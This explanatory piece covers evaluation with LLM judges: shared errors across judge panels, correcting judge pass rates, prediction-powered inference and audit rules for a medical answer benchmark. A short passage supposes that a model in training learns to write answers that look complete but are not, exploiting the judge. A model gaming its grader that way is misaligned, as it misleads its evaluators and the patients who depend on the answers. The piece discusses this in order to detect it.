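When judges make the same mistake, they agree with each other, so there is no disagreement for an expert to look into. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people.

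The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on about 99.99%. On the other 681 pairs, the models' majority verdict was wrong about 251 times. Sending every disagreement to a person would therefore have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but the person would have had to read two thirds of the pairs. People also disagreed strongly about many of these pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings.

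A common way to express the effect of shared errors is

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For Kohli's nine judges, r was 0.39, which gives about 2.2. The formula describes how much uncertainty the panel removes and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. On two of Kohli's three sets of sentence pairs, the best single judge clearly beat the panel, and on the third they were about equal.

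Using judges from different companies doesn't prevent shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. On one benchmark, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Small open-weight judges made errors that were almost uncorrelated with those of the frontier models (about 0.07), but they were right only 66% of the time.

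We can use these figures to estimate what a second judge adds. Suppose the first judge is wrong on 8% of the comparisons, and an expert reviews every comparison where the two judges disagree.

| Second judge | Share an expert must review | Share of the first judge's errors this catches |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 6% | 40% |
| A small open-weight model | 35% | 55% |

Reviewing a random 35% of the verdicts would catch 35% of the errors, so the small model is a fairly inefficient way to choose which verdicts experts review. Choosing them with the frontier model uses expert time much better, but it leaves 60% of the errors among the verdicts on which the two judges agree, and about 5% of those verdicts would be wrong.

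Confident errors may be even harder to expose in this way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three LLM judges 84 cases in which JEV was confident but contradicted the label. The LLMs agreed with JEV in 242 of the 252 verdicts. In some of these cases the label could be wrong, which is another reason for an expert to read them.

Giving more weight to consistent judges doesn't remove shared errors either. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate each judge's reliability without human labels, from how well its choices fit a single ranking. Weighting judges by these estimates worked better than simple averaging on their datasets, but judges that all prefer longer answers can still be perfectly consistent.

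Experts therefore need to read a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. The sample can't be tiny, because even if they read 100 verdicts and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

Shared errors also affect significance tests. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, their 1,000 votes are not independent. When Hossain and colleagues treated such votes as independent, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair of answers once.

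### Correcting the pass rate

Once experts have graded a random sample, the team can correct the judge's overall pass rate. This takes two figures from the sample. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's observed pass rate includes the good answers it passes and the bad ones it lets through:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

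Solving for the true rate gives

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge marks 70% of the 2,000 medical answers as complete, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. The true rate is then 0.40 ÷ 0.65, or about 62%. The judge passes 1,169 of the 1,231 complete answers and 231 of the 769 incomplete ones, for a total of 1,400, or 70% of the 2,000.

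The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, so the result needs a confidence interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ good answers, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ bad ones. The 95% interval is roughly θ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues add minor adjustments for small samples. If physicians graded 200 random answers and found 123 complete and 77 incomplete, the interval would run from about 54% to 69%.

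Using the physicians' 200 labels alone, without the judge, the estimate is that 61.5% of the answers were complete, with a margin of 6.7 points. The corrected judge's margin is wider, at 7.7 points, because removing the judge's bias adds uncertainty. According to Lee, Zeng and colleagues, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the corrected rate can improve on the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbots, was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

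Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the experts' pass rate and uses the judge to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a version called PPI++:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

The weight λ is larger when the judge's verdicts track the experts' more closely. In the medical test it would be about 0.73. If the judge passed 71% of the sample and 70% of all the answers, the sample was slightly easier than average, so the estimate would fall from 61.5% to 60.8%. The margin would be about 5.1 points. Without the judge, physicians would need to label about 350 answers to match that margin. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this number the effective sample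 size.

The correction formula requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the labelled answers and the answers being tested. The share of good answers may differ, so a team can reuse old labels. Prediction-powered inference, in its basic form, requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of those being tested. With either method, the team should fix the number of labels in advance, because an ordinary interval is no longer valid if the team keeps adding labels until it likes the result.

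Reusing old labels is risky when comparing models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but it was 12.7 points lower in the judge's raw scores and 33 points lower after correction with shared labels, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's, so one set of error rates didn't fit both models.

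PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. The direction was right, but the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points did not contain the true difference. No correction gave a reliable estimate with a judge this poor.

Training can cause the same problem by changing the answers the judge grades. Suppose the policy learns to write answers that look complete when they aren't, and the judge's specificity falls to 50%. If the judge still passes 70% of the answers, the true rate is 0.20 ÷ 0.45, or about 44%. The number of complete answers has fallen from 1,231 to 889, but the old calibration would still give 62% because the observed score hasn't changed.

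The team therefore has to repeat the calibration with the new policy's answers whenever the policy changes. An anchor set can't replace this step, because its frozen outputs can't show that a new policy has learned to fool the judge. The new sample also needs enough bad answers. With about 100 bad answers in each of the old and new samples, the team would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 70% to 50%.

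### The rules for the medical test

| | Dose | Completeness | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides | A dated edition of the formulary | An LLM judge, with a physician's answer as an example | An LLM judge with a short rubric |
| What a person reviews | Flags, and questions the formulary doesn't cover | Disagreements between judges, conflicting criteria and a random sample | The same |
| Who may override | Nobody for a single answer; a pharmacist and a physician can correct the key | Two physicians who agree | Two trained raters who agree |

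An LLM finds the passage that states the dose, and a program compares the figure with the formulary. Finding the passage involves some judgement, so people should check a sample of those extractions too. A wrong dose fails the whole answer, however complete or kind it is. Using a program for the comparison follows *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), whose procedure assigns checks against known facts to code and has experts grade without seeing the judges' scores.

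Suppose the patient with the cold weighs only 42 kg, and a physician flags the question because they think the general adult maximum is too high. If the pharmacist and another physician agree, they lower the figure in the key, and the program rescores every system's answer to that question so that the comparison stays fair.

The team should check the judge separately on completeness and tone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some criteria. The team should also compare the judge with each physician as well as with their combined label, because *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, combined labels often make a judge appear to match or surpass people.

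Besides the verdicts and overrides, the log has to record why each answer went to a person. Disputed answers are harder than average, so mixing them into the random sample would make the judge look worse than it is. The team can calculate results for the two groups separately and then combine them. Suppose the judges disagree on 130 of the 2,000 answers and the physicians pass 52 of them. If the pass rate in a random sample of the other 1,870 is 63%, the estimated overall rate is (52 + 0.63 × 1,870) ÷ 2,000, or 61.5%.

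These events should trigger a new audit:

- **New policy:** physicians label a fresh random sample, and the team recalculates the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
- **New judge or judge prompt:** the team rescores the anchor set and the latest physician-labelled sample.
- **New formulary edition:** a pharmacist checks every question whose entry has changed.
- **New scoring rule:** people relabel the affected answers before the team publishes a score, as *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) requires in its benchmark of AI agents.
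- **Too many errors in unanimous verdicts:** if physicians reject more than, say, 5% of a random sample, they read a larger one and the team looks for a shared cause.

Checking completeness takes about 38 hours if two physicians read each of the 130 disputed answers, one reads each of 200 others, and each reading takes five minutes. One physician would need about 167 hours to read all 2,000 answers. The team would have to repeat most of the 38 hours of work for each new policy, so during training it might check only the versions it is considering for release, plus a few in between to see whether the policy has started to exploit the judge's errors.
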